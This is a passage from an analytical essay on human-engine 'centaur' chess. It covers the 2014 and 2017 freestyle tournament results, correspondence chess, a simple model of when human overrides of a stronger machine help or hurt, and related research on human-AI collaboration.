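Cowen was more hopeful about disagreement between engines. A puzzle in Lipton and Regan's *Playing Chess With the Devil* (2015) shows how someone with no chess skill could use an engine to correct its own mistakes. The puzzle's program plays perfectly except in one position. Before each move, the user has the program play itself from every possible next position. If the recommended move loses and another wins, the user plays the winning move. Under the puzzle's assumptions, the user and program together play perfectly, although neither could alone. With two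 programs, a disagreement can likewise reveal that one has made a mistake.

But this procedure does not require a person. One reader commented that a human with several engines should be compared with an automatic system that combines the same engines. This seems right, and it weakens much of the evidence for teams. The CEGT matches pitted single engines against each other, so a team that played above their level may have gained from having several engines rather than from human judgement.

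Cowen himself worried that, as engines improved, people had to search deeper to find a serious disagreement between them and had less idea which one to trust. Choosing had been easier when everyone knew that Fritz was good in endings or that Deep Blue misunderstood blocked pawns. In *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), he conceded that teamwork in chess was "a loser" for the moment, but still considered judging between engines that disagree the most likely way for people to become useful again.

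### How much time people needed

The forum players mostly thought people could still do these things if they had enough time. Cowen's summary of the position in 2013 depends heavily on the time limit.

| Time limit | Average time per move in a 40-move game | Did a person still help in 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 seconds a game | About 1 second | No, and not for some time |
| 90 minutes a game | 2¼ minutes | Some players said no; the best teams had been ahead around 2008 |
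| One day a move | Up to 24 hours | Yes, according to the same players |

The last two rows report forum opinion. Nobody had run a controlled test at each time limit, and Cowen said his propositions needed more systematic testing. A contributor to *Centaur Chess*, an undated discussion on Chess.com, similarly judged that a chess player could add very little in games of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. These people had experience of the format, which gives their opinions some weight, but a player can easily misjudge whether a particular intervention helped.

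Time should matter, because entering moves, switching between engines and comparing their output all use up the clock. Nickel noted that an engine playing alone moves instantly while it is in its opening book and collects the added time. With 15 seconds added per move, 20 book moves put it five minutes ahead of its starting time. It also calculates without interruption while the opponent is thinking. In a 90-minute game, a person has to find improvements that outweigh all of these disadvantages. At one second a move, a person doesn't have time to read the engine's analysis.

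With a day per move, the handling overhead almost disappears, but the engine gets the extra time too. Going from 2¼ minutes to a day is a little more than nine doublings. Regan's *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) put the gain from each doubling of speed at about 30 Elo points, down from an estimated 50 ten years earlier. The gain per doubling probably falls further over such a long range, but an engine left running overnight is still much stronger than the same engine in a 90-minute game. More time increases the team's edge over the engine only if the person gains more from it than the engine does.

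The International Correspondence Chess Federation's *… but they need to use their own brains!!* recounts that Nickel beat Hydra at correspondence chess but later lost overall to six engines in the same format, even with computer help. The article's author remained convinced that people could still contribute.

If the forum players were right, when the centaur period ended depended on the time control. By 2013 it was long over in one-minute games, was ending or had just ended at 90 minutes, and continued in correspondence chess. As engines get stronger, a person needs more time to improve on their moves, and eventually even a day per move may not be enough.

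## 2014–2026: the last freestyle tournaments and correspondence chess

Freestyle chess came back in February 2014 with the Freestyle Battle, a tournament for 30 invited players on the InfinityChess server. Nickel directed it, and the prize fund was $20,000. Everyone played everyone once, at 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, entrants chose whether to play as a centaur, entering every move by hand, or let an engine play automatically. Because the last two PAL tournaments had barred automatic play, this was the first major event in almost seven years to put strong teams and unaided engines in the same field.

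After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs and engines had met 96 times. The centaurs won 24 of those games, lost 13 and drew 59, for a score of 55.7%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 40 Elo points. The standard error of that score (the typical error due to luck) is about 3 percentage points, so the score was a little under two standard errors above 50%, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Some of the centaurs' lead also came from the draw for colours. They had White in 54 of the 96 games, and they scored 65% with White but only 44% with Black. Weighting the two colours equally lowers their overall score to 54.4%, a lead of about 31 Elo points. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that the centaurs mainly knew how to exploit an opening advantage, and that their superiority almost vanished when they didn't get one. If so, much of the human contribution was preparation,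 which the operator of an unaided engine could also supply by improving its opening book.

The results also depended on which engine the centaurs faced.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, various versions | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

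Cryptic was a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on much bigger machines than the four- and six-core PCs most participants used. Nickel thought the hardware probably explained Cryptic's good results in engine-only events. Thirty games are too few to be sure that Cryptic was harder for centaurs than Stockfish, but the even score is what one would expect if a large computer could offset the advantage of a good human partner.

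Anson Williams, the 2007 champion, won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with a team that played as Intagrand. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) gives his final score as 20½ out of 29, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala of the Philippines. Williams had three helpers, including a specialist in opening books. Alcala played alone on rented machines, according to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*. Williams scored six points more than an average entrant would expect to, a gap of nearly four standard errors, so luck can't explain his result. Some entrants in 2014 were better than others, whether through skill, preparation or equipment.

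*Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists 15 games in which an accident changed the result or might have. Molina attributed seven to mouse slips or mistyped moves. Others involved engine bugs and a player who resigned a position that was only slightly worse. After he removed such games, the gap in performance between the top two and the third-placed player shrank to 20 or 30 Elo points. Mouse slips happen because a person enters the moves, but they have nothing to do with judgement, and better software could prevent them.

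The Internet Chess Club ran a much smaller event, the Ultimate Chess Championship, in October 2015. Entrants could use any help they liked, and games started with 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. The winner, ENGINEMASTER, took $1,000, and six of the other seven finalists tied for second. The results don't show which entrants let an engine play alone, so they can't be used to compare teams with engines.

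### The 2017 Ultimate Challenge

InfinityChess held another $20,000 tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, in spring 2017. The details don't support the idea that people had become a handicap, though accounts of the tournament usually say that an engine entry called Zor came first and the best centaur third.

The most useful record comes from Molina, who played in the event. He posted it on the TalkChess forum under his playing name: Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, calculated performance ratings for every entrant after 20 games. He left out forfeits and disconnections and corrected some results that mouse slips had decided. Leaving aside entries with only a game or two, these were the top engines and the three centaurs with the highest scores:

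| Entry | Mode | Score | Wins | Draws | Losses | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Engine | 11½ / 20 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 2600 |
| Soloman | Engine | 11½ / 20 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 2594 |
| Thomas_A_Anderson | Centaur | 11 / 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 2589 |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Centaur | 11 / 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 2588 |
| Deepthroat | Centaur | 11 / 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 2578 |

Zor scored 57.5% and the best centaurs 55%. The whole difference is one game that Zor won and the centaurs drew.

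To see how little that means, take a player who draws 90% of games, wins 5% and loses 5%. A draw is exactly the average result, and a win or a loss is half a point away from it. The variance per game is therefore 0.10 × 0.5², or 0.025, and the standard deviation is 0.158. Over 20 games the standard error of the score is

0.158 / √20 = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Near an even score, one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so each player's rating has a standard error of about 25 points. The difference between two such ratings has a standard error of about 35. Zor was 11 points ahead of the best centaur, less than a third of that. For an 11-point gap to reach two standard errors, each of them would have had to play about 800 games.

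Luck alone could have produced the top scores. The table covers 744 games, 89% of which were draws. If all 80 entrants had been equally strong, about three would still have reached 11½ out of 20, and two actually did.

Zor was also lucky in its opponents. All three of its wins came in its first 12 games. Ozymandias noted at that point that Zor was the only leading player to have faced two opponents rated more than 200 points below it. The second opponent repeated a line up to move 26 that had already lost four rounds earlier.

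Zor may not have outscored the best centaur in the official standings. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a later discussion of the event, Ozymandias mentioned that Soloman had tied for first, and quoted Roland del Rio, who played as Thomas_A_Anderson, as saying that only the tie-break had put him third. If both remarks are right, the best centaur finished level on points with Zor.

The first tie-break was the sum of each player's opponents' scores. During the tournament the organisers announced that they would leave out the two lowest scores, which helped anyone who had met two very weak opponents. The organisers presented this as a clarification, but Ozymandias considered it a change of the rules.

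### Teams and engines across the whole 2017 field

The full table gives more information than a comparison of the top two or three players. The entries labelled as centaurs scored 209½ points in 425 games, or 49.3%, and the engine entries scored 534½ in 1,063, or 50.3%. Two centaurs playing each other always share one point, so the centaurs' three-point shortfall from an even score must come entirely from games against engines. The engines therefore won six more of those games than they lost.

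The table doesn't give the number of games between centaurs and engines, but random pairing would have produced about 300. On that assumption, the centaurs scored about 49% against the engines, which puts them roughly 7 Elo points behind, with a standard error of about 7 points. This is a far more precise test than Zor against Thomas_A_Anderson, and there is still no clear difference.

Twenty-five entrants played in both modes, presumably on much the same equipment, so their results can be compared with and without their own intervention. They scored 48.4% as centaurs and 49.8% when they let the engine play. Most of the gap comes from one weak entrant, Olivierevan, without whom the figures are 49.8% and 50.0%.

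The table's faults carry over into these sums. Ozymandias found eight games listed under the wrong mode in the official database, of which five were centaur games and three were engine games. He worked this out partly from the time stamps on the moves and may have missed others. In the *$20,000 ICUC* discussion, he wrote that the organisers deleted the centaur labels after he reported the errors. Players also chose when to switch modes, which would distort the comparison if, for example, they played as centaurs only against weak opponents or let the engine play only when they were busy.

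Centaurs finished ahead of unaided engines in 2014 but not in 2017. The fields were different, since the 2014 players came by invitation, and the 2014 lead was itself uncertain. But if centaurs had still been 30 or 40 rating points stronger in 2017, they should have finished well ahead over some 300 games. The 2017 results show no measurable advantage from adding a human to the engine, and no good evidence of harm.

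### How draws limit the measurable advantage

Suppose a fraction D of the games are draws and the stronger side wins all the others. Its score is then

D/2 + (1 − D) = 1 − D/2

When 90% of games are drawn, a side that wins all the others scores 55%. The Elo formula converts that score to a lead of only 35 points, the largest possible with that many draws.

| Share of games drawn | Highest possible score | Largest possible Elo lead |
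|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 147 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

The leaders of 2017 were already at this limit. Zor and Soloman drew 85% of their games, the three centaurs drew 90%, and all five won the rest, so they could have done better only by turning draws into wins.

Beating an engine had become very hard. Chess from the normal starting position appears to be a draw with correct play, so a player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. A team might understand a position much better than the opposing engine and still only draw, because the engine plays well enough to hold. In 2014, 61% of games between centaurs and engines were draws, which left room for a large advantage to show in the results, but by 2017 there was little room left.

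Thomas Zipproth, who built an opening library called Cerebellum and entered an engine that used it, said that most decisive games in 2017 came from errors in opening books or from a small group of weak entrants. About eighteen months earlier, he had noticed that he could repair almost any difficult opening position by calculating more lines and adding them to the library. The exceptions were very closed positions, fortresses (positions where the weaker side's defense can't be broken) and some endings.

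Longer thinking time only partly explains the draws. In an August 2017 engine tournament on the same server, engines had just 12 minutes plus a second per move, and over 90% of the games were drawn. Many followed the Marshall Attack, an opening in which Black gives up a pawn for active pieces. Ozymandias found that the opening's main line ended in a draw 91% of the time in a collection of more than half a million recent engine games.

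Players suggested remedies such as banning the Marshall or starting from less balanced openings. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Thomas A. Anderson proposed that opponents play each starting position twice, once with each colour, so that neither would gain from an uneven opening. InfinityChess later suspended its server.

### What the freestyle players thought

The best centaur players of 2017 disagreed about whether they still contributed anything. Patrik Schoupal, who played as EtaoinShrdlu, had entered these tournaments since at least 2006 and had just finished among the leaders. He thought he might stop playing, and wrote in June 2017 that the "draw death" of chess had arrived, that engines could now draw a game on their own, and that people could no longer suggest anything the engines hadn't already found.

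Thomas A. Anderson replied that he enjoyed the games of Schoupal and a few others because they contained good moves that were not the engines' first choice. Both statements can be true, since a move that an engine ranks second may be more interesting than its first choice and lead to the same draw.

Jef Kaan, a correspondence player from the Netherlands, was more confident. He said he did better as a centaur because he could use his own opening analysis and, at critical moments, pick an aggressive move that one of several engines rated well and that suited his intuition. Ozymandias looked at two of Kaan's wins and thought the opponent's opening book had more or less lost one of the games, while the other win had more merit but also began with a bad book move. He agreed with Kaan that a centaur plays better than an engine, but he considered the difference negligible and called playing as a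 centaur a matter of style more than strength.

Schoupal's opinion deserves more weight than Kaan's, since it went against his own interest and he had a longer record of success. But none of these players could know what would have happened if they had left their engine alone.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess gives people days for each move, and so the best chance of finding something an engine has missed. But its results are hard to use as evidence that teams are stronger than engines, because engines don't enter the championships on their own and a world champion has only outplayed other teams.

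Leonardo Ljubicic, a Croatian engineer, won the 28th world championship final, which ran from 2013 to 2016. He won four games and drew twelve. The Washington Times (2016) reports that 87% of the games in the final were draws and that two players drew all 16 of theirs. Ljubicic said that nobody could achieve a significant result any more without engines and databases. He attributed success to having the time and patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent".

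His game against the German player Hans-Hermann Clever gives some idea of what he meant. On move 32 he gave up a bishop to expose Black's king, with no immediate win in sight, and Black resigned 22 moves later. He had Stockfish's help, so it is unclear from the game whether he or the engine thought of the sacrifice.

Ljubicic was probably better than his average opponent, but a single final can't establish that. If 17 equally strong players each played one another once and 13% of their games had a winner, someone would finish with at least four more wins than losses by luck in about one final out of seven.

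Later winners had even lower scores. The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) contrasts this with Hans Berliner, who won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses, long before engines were useful. Edwards also says that strong correspondence events now regularly end with every game drawn, which leaves no evidence of any difference between the players.

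Edwards describes three of his games to explain what he contributed. Against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, he reached a position for which a leading opening book gave only one move, castling. Engines of the time also rated castling best because it won a pawn. But it led to an ending with queens and bishops, the bishops on opposite colours, in which Black could block the dark squares and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and won an ending with rooks and the same kind of bishops. The difference between the two endings lay well beyond the engines' search depth.

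In 2017 Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, with a new bishop move he had prepared before the game. The move seems at first to lose a piece. The refutation appears only several moves later, so engines searching at low depth had passed over the move. He says a person had the idea and a computer confirmed it.

By the world championship final, which began in 2020, this no longer worked so well. Against Sergey Osipov, Edwards chose an opening with a fixed pawn structure and planned to make Black advance one pawn step by step until White's rooks could break through on the other side. By his count, getting the pawn to its second stop took 37 moves. He believed he could force it one square further, but only by manoeuvring for more than 50 moves, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. He tried something else, and the game was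 drawn after 119 moves.

If Edwards is right about the plan, it is a good example of human thinking that differs from an engine's, but it earned him only the same half point as a 30-move draw. He attributes the change to neural-network engines, especially Leela and recent versions of Stockfish, and thinks that long manoeuvres in fixed structures may be people's main remaining hope.

The case for a larger human role comes from Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion. Nastasio (2018) interviewed him in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, when he was ranked ninth in the country and still using a computer he had owned since 2008. Morrow said that copying an engine's moves could earn a player a fairly decent rating but not take anyone to the top. He listed the possible moves by type of piece, made the engine examine each of them as well as moves neither he nor the engine had considered,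 followed the lines some way and wrote down the results. He did not always choose the move with the highest evaluation.

A strong player's results with a ten-year-old computer are some evidence that hardware does not decide everything, but frequent draws weaken that evidence. When most opponents are content to draw and an old machine is good enough to draw against them, a player can keep a high rating without adding much to the machine's play.

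Morrow also misjudged programs like Leela, which learn by playing against themselves. He doubted that they could catch up with the knowledge stored in correspondence databases, but five years later Edwards named Leela among the engines that had transformed the game. Morrow was more accurate about draws. He expected that players would soon be able to prepare a set of safe openings and never lose, and that correspondence chess between centaurs wouldn't last much longer in its existing form.

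A reader who commented on the interview denied that Morrow contributed any chess ability and called his method a brute-force examination of computer lines. Another replied that chess knowledge was largely irrelevant to centaurs anyway, since Williams had been a 1600-rated player. If they are right, the best centaurs mostly contribute diligence in telling an engine where to look, which a program could take over.

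The correspondence federation knows that wins have become scarce. Its 2023 congress in Amsterdam considered a proposal for a new tie-break, which Edwards hoped would encourage more competitive play. A tie-break can separate players who finish level and may persuade some to take risks, but it can't make their engines blunder.

### Would more hardware do the same job?

One of two common readings of this evidence is that people still help a little, at least when they have days to think. Ljubicic, Edwards and Morrow all describe ideas that they say their engines would not have found unprompted, and the 2014 results also give some support to this reading. In principle, a team need never do worse than its engine, because it can copy the engine's move whenever it has nothing better. This assumes that its members can tell when they have something better and don't waste time or make mouse slips.

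The other reading is that a bigger computer would more easily add whatever people still add. Cryptic's even score in 2014 fits this reading, as do the many human ideas that an engine would have found by searching deeper. Zipproth listed three remaining ways to win a game: a very fast machine, sound play, and repeating lines in which opponents had gone wrong before. An engine can use all three without a human partner, provided someone has prepared its opening book.

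The two readings can both be true. If a person added 10 Elo points on equal hardware and four times the hardware added 20, people would still help, but it would also make sense to replace them with more hardware. The draw ceiling complicates both claims, because neither a person nor a faster computer can beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

A match could settle most of this. A human-computer team would play against the same engines it uses, managed by an automatic program. Both sides would have equal hardware and the same time limit of several days a move. They would play each opening twice, once with each colour, and the openings would be unbalanced enough to produce wins.

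The match would have to be long. At a 90% draw rate, 480 games give a standard error of about 5 Elo points, so a measured advantage of 10 would be two standard errors above zero. Twenty-four strong correspondence players could each play 20 of those games, a normal load for many of them. Even then, if the true advantage were 10 points, the measured advantage would fall below 10 about half the time by chance.

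If the team won, the organisers could repeat the match, doubling the engines' hardware each time until the score was even. The number of doublings would measure the human partner's contribution. If the team didn't win, the result would still limit how large its advantage could be at that pace. The players should also record the automatic program's choice before making their own, so anyone could later replay the games from each override and see whether it had helped.

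## Why human corrections stop helping a stronger machine

A human partner's value depends on how often the engine makes mistakes and how well the person spots them. A simple model shows how a person who once helped can start to hurt the team's play as the engine improves. The model's numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them for centaurs.

Suppose the machine makes the wrong choice in a share e of decisions. The person catches and fixes a share s of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share a of the machine's good choices. If fixing an error gains as much as spoiling a good choice loses, overrides help on balance only when

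s·e > a·(1 − e)

A fairly good human partner might catch half of the machine's errors (s = 50%) and spoil 5% of its good choices (a = 5%). If the machine errs 10% of the time, then in 100 decisions the person fixes 5 errors and spoils 4.5 good choices, so the team does slightly better than the machine alone. If the machine errs 1% of the time, the person fixes 0.5 errors and spoils 4.95 good choices. Gains and losses are equal when the machine's error rate is e = a / (a + s) = 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1%.

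| Machine's error rate | Errors fixed per 100 decisions | Good choices spoiled per 100 | Net gain | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 4 | +6 | 14% |
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 4.75 | −2.25 | 7.25% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 4.95 | −4.45 | 5.45% |

The person has the same skill in every row. Errors have become rarer, so there is less to fix and more to spoil.

The last column shows why a player might not notice. The team makes fewer errors with each better machine, so the player's results keep improving even as the overrides do more harm. To break even with a machine that errs 1% of the time, this player would have to cut wrong overrides from one good choice in 20 to about one in 200, while still catching half of the machine's errors.

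Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, apply the same accounting to teams of AI models. They gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three models and took each model's most common answer out of 16 attempts. A second model could then override that answer if enough of its own eight attempts agreed on a different one. When the second model was weaker and needed five or six matching attempts to override, it spoiled more answers than it fixed. The net changes were at most 1.19 percentage points and could have been due to chance. No pairing clearly beat the stronger model alone.

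### Rare errors are harder to catch

Holding s at 50% is probably too generous to the person. As engines improve, the obvious mistakes disappear first, and those that remain tend to lie deeper than most people can see. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output, reports that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. If s fell from 50% to 25%, the break-even error rate would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%, and the person would become a handicap sooner.

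Having plenty of time doesn't remove the problem. Edwards writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he recently checked his old correspondence games with neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. He had days for each move in those games, and had cherished them for years.

People can also learn from engines. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who did better afterwards. For a centaur, though, this learning should mostly reduce a, since a player who understands the machine's good moves will reject fewer of them. It does less for s, because concepts drawn from the machine are a poor guide to what it misses.

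### When a correction is worth more than a mistake costs

Fixing and spoiling rarely have equal stakes. If a fix gains G and a spoiled choice loses L, the condition becomes

s·e·G > a·(1 − e)·L

With s and a as before, the break-even error rate falls from 9.1% to about 1% if fixing a bad choice gains ten times what spoiling a good one loses. It rises to 23% if spoiling loses three times what fixing gains.

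Edwards's rook move against Cruzado Duenas won a game that the engines' preferred move would probably have drawn, so overriding the engines gained half a point. That gain could make up for dozens of overrides that merely swap one safe move for another. But in a sharp position where only one move avoids defeat, a single wrong override loses at least half a point.

The centaurs of 2017 did no measurable harm, although the model with a = 5% predicts a lot. This may be because most second-best moves still draw in a game heading for a draw, so a wrong override usually doesn't change the result. For the same reason, correcting the engine's small errors doesn't improve the result. Players may also have rejected the engine's choice much less often than the model assumes.

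A person should therefore override the machine only when a correction would help a lot and a mistake would do little harm. To do this, the person must be able to recognise those cases as well as find a better move.

### Why not just accept the machine's move?

If the person accepts every move the machine suggests, the team plays only as well as the machine would alone. To do better, the person has to reject some of those moves, but rejecting the wrong ones makes the team worse.

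A person's confidence is a poor guide to when they should overrule a stronger machine. Suppose a person is 95% sure of each answer to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right, while the machine gets 990 right. If the person is right on five of the machine's ten errors, they must be wrong on 45 of the 990 questions the machine got right. The two therefore disagree on 50 questions, and the person is right on only five of those. Their 95% confidence is accurate across all 1,000 questions, but they are right only 10% of the time when the machine disagrees.

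In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general result of this kind. They consider yes-or-no questions on which each partner gives a probability, and assume that the probabilities are accurate on average, so that the answer is yes in 70% of the cases a partner rates at 70%. A fixed rule, such as averaging the probabilities or following the more confident partner, then turns them into one answer. Unless the rule nearly always follows the same partner, it does worse than the less accurate partner in some situations.

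The exception is when one partner is never wrong when completely sure, because the other can then safely defer to that certainty. A person could therefore override the machine only when it makes an obvious blunder. This is sensible, but it leaves the person less to do as engines get stronger and make fewer such blunders. Ma and Zhang saw a similar trade-off. When a weaker model needed seven or eight matching attempts to override an answer, it fixed more answers than it spoiled, but at eight it changed the answer on only two distinct questions.

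The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't rule out a good team. Peng and colleagues point out that partners can do better if they use past cases to learn when each of them tends to be right. The PAL players had this kind of knowledge about Fritz and Shredder. It becomes harder to acquire as the machine improves, because a player needs examples of the machine's errors. If the machine errs in 1% of its decisions, a player has to examine about 10,000 decisions to find a hundred errors, and a new version of the engine may make different ones.

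People don't reliably defer to a machine even when deferring would help them. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment in which participants who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time.

### A simulated team with a perfect chooser

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) used two neural networks to study how much a team could gain if it always knew which member to trust. The human was represented by Maia, which was trained only on human games and played at about a 1900 rating, and the machine by the self-taught engine Leela. Neither searched ahead. They played as a team against Stockfish. When both recommended the same move, the team played it, and when they disagreed, a separate chooser picked one of the two moves.

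Shoresh and Loewenstein compared several choosers over 1,000 games each, playing both colours from each of 500 opening positions. One was a much stronger engine, a newer Stockfish, which chose the better of the two moves. Another was a network trained on game results to choose between the partners. Its input included the position but not the recommended moves. To train it, they took positions in which Maia and Leela had disagreed, played out the game after each partner's move and recorded the result.

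The third closely approximated a perfect chooser. When the partners disagreed, it tried both moves, had the stronger partner finish each game against a copy of the actual opponent, and chose the move with the better result. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who chooses when they disagree | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Always Leela | 35.2% |
| Always Maia | 40.0% |
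| Strong engine, minimal search | 47.8% |
| Strong engine, best result at any depth | 50.1% |
| Learned chooser | 54.4% |
| Near-perfect chooser | 79.9% |

The learned chooser put the team about 14 percentage points above Maia alone, or roughly 100 Elo points. The near-perfect chooser put it 40 percentage points above, so the learned one achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

Part of the 40-point figure reflects foreknowledge of the game rather than anything useful in Maia's play. The near-perfect chooser had access to the opponent's replies, which no centaur has, so it could have benefited from almost any second source of moves by checking which move won. Replacing Maia's suggestions with random reasonable moves would be a good way to measure how large that part is.

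The strong engine, which searched 15 half-moves deep, would have scored 94.2% playing its own moves, but the team never scored much above 50% when the engine chose between Maia's and Leela's moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", meaning that the engine evaluates each move as if an expert will play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela will. It may choose a move that wins only if someone finds five difficult follow-ups.

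In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when an engine advises people. A person who takes one brilliant move from an engine and then plays on alone may end up worse off than with a plainer move. The researchers trained a network on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating would move and how their games would end. The network could then recommend the move with the best expected result for that player, which wasn't always Stockfish's first choice. In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, this advice significantly improved the results of weak and average players, and it worked as well as Stockfish's for strong players.

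### Unequal partners

The equal team resembles the early centaur period at best. Shoresh and Loewenstein then left Maia unchanged and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, raising the opponent's strength to match. With the weakest of the three, the learned chooser still beat Leela alone, though by less than before, and the strong engine now did better than the learned chooser. With the other two, neither the learned chooser nor the strong engine gave the team any advantage, but the near-perfect chooser still gave it a considerable one.

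It did so while rarely picking Maia's move, which suggests that the weaker partner's useful contributions were few but important. This is the low-e end of the override model. Maia still had some moves worth playing, but they were hard to find among the many disagreements in which Leela was right.

Simple rules for finding those moves didn't work. Chess players once had a rule of trusting the machine with tactics and the person with pawn structures. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked at 15 features of the positions where the learned chooser had preferred one partner or the other, including the number of pieces, the pawn structure and the king's freedom. No single feature separated the two groups well. A chooser trained only to add up weighted features picked the same partner every time. A complex network using the same features gave the equal team an advantage, with a score of 47%, but nobody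 could turn that network into advice for a player.

Unlike Maia, the human in a real centaur team can have the engine search a candidate move more deeply, compare several engines, or spend an hour on one decision. Maia also matches human players' moves only a little more than half the time, and it can't explain its choices. The simulation is good evidence that picking out a weaker partner's best ideas is hard when the chooser sees only two recommendations, but it is weaker evidence about Edwards working with an engine and three days to think.

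### Which human skills still counted

If players seldom add much by choosing moves, the repeated wins of some players need another explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same people in three kinds of tournament: conventional ones without computers, centaur ones, and ones in which their engines played alone. The sample covered 112 players and games from 2000 to 2017.

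In conventional games, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the player's own rating had almost no effect, with a higher rating only very slightly reducing the risk of losing. Krakowski and colleagues found no effect of the rating in engine games.

The engine's rating didn't predict results either, but engine strength may still matter. Nearly everyone could get one of the top engines cheaply or for free, so the engines were too similar to account for large differences in results.

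A player's earlier record in the same format did predict results. A player whose record was one standard deviation better was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. In engine games, players with better records lost less often. Skill at working with engines was unrelated to conventional chess skill in centaur games and showed signs of a negative relationship with it in engine games. Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Of these, ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, and only six, whose ratings averaged 1994, had an official chess rating. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a quiz experiment, likewise found that teams' own skill at answering questions did not predict how well they used AI.

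The study measures skill by past results, so any advantage a player keeps from one event to the next, such as a fast computer or a private opening book, would look like skill. The statistical controls don't include hardware. The engine-only part of the study is also very small, with 122 games in the main analysis and 74 once the engine's rating is included. With those 74 games, the effect of past results is no longer statistically significant.

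It also compares players with one another, not teams with engines. Some centaurs can be consistently better than others even if all of them would do just as well by accepting every engine move. The best centaurs might be those who interfere least, which would fit both the override model and the lack of an effect from chess skill.

### From choosing moves to choosing machines

Krakowski and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation, in which useful human work shifted to preparing the engine. Players in engine tournaments chose the engine, adjusted its settings and built its opening databases. A player might tune an engine to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses, or pick settings the opponent wouldn't expect. Players who had used a wider range of engines also lost fewer centaur games, which at least suggests that knowing the tools helped.

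Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between tasks in which a person and a machine together beat either alone and tasks in which the stronger partner does at least as well without help. As machines improve, choosing moves becomes a task of the second kind. A person who keeps intervening then becomes an "asymmetric error channel", with many chances to spoil a good choice and few to improve a bad one. Setting goals, selecting tools and handling unusual cases may benefit from teamwork for longer.

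Chess players clearly did move to such work. In 2006, switching from Fritz to Rybka probably helped more than most overrides. By 2017, Zipproth was repairing whole opening lines in a library that his engine could use without him. It is less clear how much people add this way. Krakowski and colleagues searched players' forums and tournament reports and found no source that explained exactly how people added value in engine tournaments. They think this is partly because players seldom reveal their settings.

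Tuning an engine can also stop helping, because the override model applies to settings as well as to moves. If the default settings are wrong in a share e of cases, a player who changes them gains only if he fixes more cases than he spoils. Few players can test a change of settings as thoroughly as Stockfish's developers do. Choosing an engine also matters less when the best ones are free and similar in strength.

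Krakowski and colleagues expect the skill to last because people acquire it through experience and rivals can't easily copy it. That protects a good operator against other operators, but not against better software, and advances in software can spread quickly. The free engine Leela used AlphaZero's neural-network approach within months, and Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. After that, anyone could get the benefit by downloading an engine, without knowing how to tune it.

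## 2010–2025: chess as a forecast for other kinds of work

Kasparov published his essay in February 2010, two years after the last PAL tournament. Most of the books that applied his conclusion to ordinary work appeared around 2013, when strong freestyle players were already unsure whether they could still improve on a good engine.

### The team as a lasting model

Cowen made the fullest case in *Average Is Over* (2013). Long extracts appear in Gwern's *Miscellaneous*, a page of notes by the essayist Gwern Branwen, who drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Cowen expected direct cooperation between people and machines to change much of the economy, including many service jobs. He took four lessons from freestyle chess:

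1. Teams of people and computers do best.
2. The person running the machine needn't be an expert in the task.
3. Below some level of skill, a person makes the team worse than the machine alone.
4. Knowing one's own limits matters more than it used to.

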